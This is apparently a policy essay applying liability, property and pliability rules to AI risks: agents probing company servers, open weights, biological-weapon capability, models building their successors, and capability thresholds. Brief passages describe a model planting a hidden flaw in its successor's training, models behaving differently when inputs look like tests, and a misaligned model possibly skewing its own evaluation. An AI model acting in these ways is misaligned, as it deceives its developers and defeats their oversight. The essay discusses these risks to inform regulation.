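A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would cut the connection without being told to. If victims recovered only a fifth of their losses, it would expect to pay $600,000 and would keep the connection. The economic argument therefore favours liability when victims notice break-ins and can prove their losses, and a ban on uncontrolled access when they cannot. The argument from consent favours a ban on testing agents against a particular company's servers without permission, because the developer can ask the company first. Insolvency matters less here, at least for the largest developers and for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

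A law could combine a ban on uncontrolled access with strict liability for leaks. But if some dangerous behaviour appeared only on the real internet, a ban would keep testers from finding it before release. It would then be better to let an agency approve individual tests under close supervision.

### Open release of a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Most leading developers keep them private and let customers use the model through a website or a software interface. In an open release, the developer posts the weights online for anyone to download, copy and modify.

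Ramakrishnan describes an open release as an irreversible gift to the world of all the model's abilities, including any that retraining could bring out. People with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards, and researchers have not yet managed to design safeguards that resist removal. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the copies or correct flaws it discovers later.

This makes payment unreliable. If a criminal runs a modified copy on a private computer, the developer has no record of it, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. Courts might also hesitate to hold the developer liable. They have generally refused to impose strict liability on the maker of a sound component when another manufacturer puts it into a defective product, partly because the maker could not insure against every possible use. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern may be even stronger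 for general-purpose models. He cites the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who would hold people liable for specific applications but not for the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects this approach, which would amount to Calabresi and Melamed's rule three for the model's developer.

But open release also benefits many of the people it puts at risk. Independent researchers can examine how an open model works internally, which they generally cannot do through a company's interface, and smaller companies depend less on a few large developers. Ramakrishnan thinks open release could help or harm national security, because American open models might spread American influence but could also strengthen a hostile army.

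Even when the expected benefits exceed the harm, it may be better to wait. Suppose open release is worth $300 million a year more to the world than private access, for five years, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would cause $20 billion of harm. Releasing it now produces $1.5 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $500 million. If the developer instead offers private access for a year, discovers whether the ability exists, and releases only a safe model, the expected gain is

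0.95 × 4 × $300 million = $1.14 billion.

Even if the year of private access revealed only half the dangerous models, the gain would still be $670 million. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would wait, but one that expected to escape most lawsuits might not.

A negligence rule is probably enough for a model with ordinary abilities. For one with dangerous abilities, the arguments from insolvency and consent support requiring approval before release, because a court order after release could not remove the copies already made. The answer would change if an equally capable open model were already available, since blocking another would deprive researchers of the new model without preventing much harm.

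### A model that may help make novel biological weapons

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model at CB-1 but below CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". The company reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5.

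The November model, Mythos 5.2, came somewhat closer to CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from exercises in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what score would reach it.

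Compensation would fail after a successful attack, because the harm would far exceed what the developer could pay and investigators might never trace the weapon to a model. The argument from consent is also strongest here. Both are reasons to restrict access before anyone misuses the model, but not to withhold it from everyone, because the people at risk also need new medicines.

Anthropic already uses a private form of prior approval. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but an organisation must apply for access to the more permissive Mythos. Anthropic has also blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using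 Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. But the people exposed to the risk have no say in whom Anthropic approves, and Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves.

A public agency would not have that conflict of interest, and government specialists may know more about weapons than an AI company does. But an agency might be slower to correct a rule that was too strict. In August, two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filter had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm people. If an agency had written the original filter into its regulations, scientists might have waited much longer for the change.

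The answer probably depends most on whether a model can replace those rare experts. If it clearly cannot, requiring approval would prevent few new weapons, although safeguards against known ones would still be worthwhile. If it clearly can, even approved users may be too dangerous, because a single dishonest employee could misuse the model, and banning the ability itself would be safer.

### Using models to build their successors

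Developers use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and Ramakrishnan notes that many hope to automate this work completely. In September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development.

In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who reports the estimate, thinks Anthropic was wrong to conclude that it had not reached its threshold for this risk. The estimate concerned an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, but he considers the two reasonably close.

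A model could harm third parties even if nobody outside the company that built it has used it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, was more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. For example, a model might introduce a hidden flaw into its successor's training, and the flaw might hurt someone only two generations later. A victim would struggle to prove which employee had been careless. Strict liability would avoid that difficulty if the same company had built every generation, but it could not make the company pay for a catastrophe.

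Liability has the advantage that the developer knows more about the risks than an agency would. But the developer might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and strangers cannot object to work they do not know about, so there is also a case for requiring approval. The agency would have to keep up with the research, however. If AI doubled the pace of research, a six-month review would span what used to be a year's work. Inspectors inside the company might therefore be more useful than an occasional application for permission.

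A developer can tolerate pausing this work, at least for a short time. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might extend the pause, but Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready.

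For internal use, the choice between liability and required approval depends mainly on whether people still understand and check the important changes. If they do, internal use resembles ordinary software development, and liability for leaks may cover most of the risk. If models make changes that nobody can follow, requiring approval becomes much more attractive.

### Pliability rules

The same deployment may therefore need a different rule as models improve. Bell and Parchomovsky (2002), in *Pliability Rules*, criticised Calabresi and Melamed for considering legal protection only at a single moment. Bell and Parchomovsky's "pliability rule" protects an entitlement in one way until a stated condition changes, and in another way afterwards.

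In Boomer, for example, Bell and Parchomovsky suggest that the court could have let the cement plant pay damages and operate for five years, then closed it with a permanent injunction. That would have avoided sudden job losses and eventually given the neighbours clean air. The deadline might also have encouraged the company to look for better dust control, in the hope of reaching a deal with the neighbours to stay open. This partly answers Judge Jasen's complaint that a single payment removed any reason to improve.

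The law already contains many such rules. An inventor can forbid others to use a patented invention for 20 years, after which anyone may use it for free. In some corporate takeovers, small shareholders can refuse to sell at first, but the new owner can later force them to sell at a price that a court may set.

A pliability rule for AI could add a licensing requirement once a model passes a capability threshold. Below the threshold, a developer could run a model without permission but would be strictly liable for harm to third parties and would have to carry insurance. Above it, the developer would need an agency's approval first, even for internal use, and would still have to pay for any harm. Like any licence, this approval requirement would not be a true property rule.

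Trout finds that insurance works best when the law removes the need to prove fault or makes one party exclusively liable. If the developer were that party, the caterer would not have to work out whether the travel company had made the mistake, and an insurer would know whose precautions to inspect. Exclusive developer liability would work badly for open weights, because the developer would pay for harm caused by changes it could not control. Trout's insurance mandate for catastrophes would belong mainly above the threshold, alongside approval, because most of the catastrophic risk would be there.

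### Choosing and measuring the threshold

Developers already use capability thresholds of their own.

| Developer and risk | What crosses the threshold | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Meaningfully helping novices create known threats | One model crossed it in June |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 crossed it |
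| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Not crossed, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, AI research | Signs include a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI | Not crossed, according to Anthropic, but METR's estimate is close |

Ramakrishnan is the source for OpenAI's finding. OpenAI's threshold resembles CB-1, but a novice may know less than someone with a basic technical background, so the two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions. A law would need one definition for everyone. A developer can still release a model that crosses its own threshold. Anthropic sells models at CB-1 with extra safeguards, but the legal rule would make it wait for permission.

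A developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in August, for automated AI research and for novel weapons. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold as testers learn more, but a company should not be able to change the one that determines whether it needs permission.

Developers' tests have problems too. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, points out that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the tools for testing the same model, and credits Anthropic with admitting that a misaligned model could have influenced the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurances sometimes go further than its evidence. Both criticisms are reasons for an agency to run its own tests, though neither shows that the models were unsafe. METR and the UK AI Security Institute already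 test some models before release, but an agency should not have to depend on a developer's willingness to provide access.

### When the measurement is wrong

The two possible mistakes are not equally costly. Suppose approval costs $200 million in delay, while a model above the threshold would do $10 billion of expected harm that a review would prevent. If *p* is the chance that the model is above the threshold, approval is worthwhile when

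*p* × $10 billion > $200 million,

or when *p* is more than 2 per cent. If the review would prevent only half the harm, the figure rises to 4 per cent. The law should therefore require approval even for many models that are probably below the threshold. Anthropic's "some uncertainty" about CB-2 could easily be more than 2 per cent.

This caution would delay many safe models. If 20 models each had a 5 per cent chance of being above the threshold, all 20 would need approval, although on average only one would be dangerous. The policy would cost $4 billion in delays and prevent $10 billion of harm. If each dangerous model caused $3 billion of harm instead, the policy would cost more than it saved.

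A threshold also gives developers a reason to test badly. A model just below it can go on sale immediately, while one just above has to wait, so a developer may prefer not to look for the prompt that brings out the model's full ability. Higher damages for concealing results would help, as long as the developer could pay them. The agency could also treat a model as above the threshold if its results were unreliable because it behaved differently when its input looked like a test. That might put nearly every frontier model above the threshold, but ordinary booking agents could run on weaker models.

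Honest tests can also become outdated. Ramakrishnan notes that people may not discover how to bring out a model's abilities until after its release, and that a little extra training or software is sometimes enough. The agency would therefore have to retest models when new methods appeared. If a privately hosted model turned out to be above the threshold, the agency could order the developer to suspend access until the model was approved. It could not suspend access to open weights after their release, so it would need to leave a wider margin for error before allowing it.
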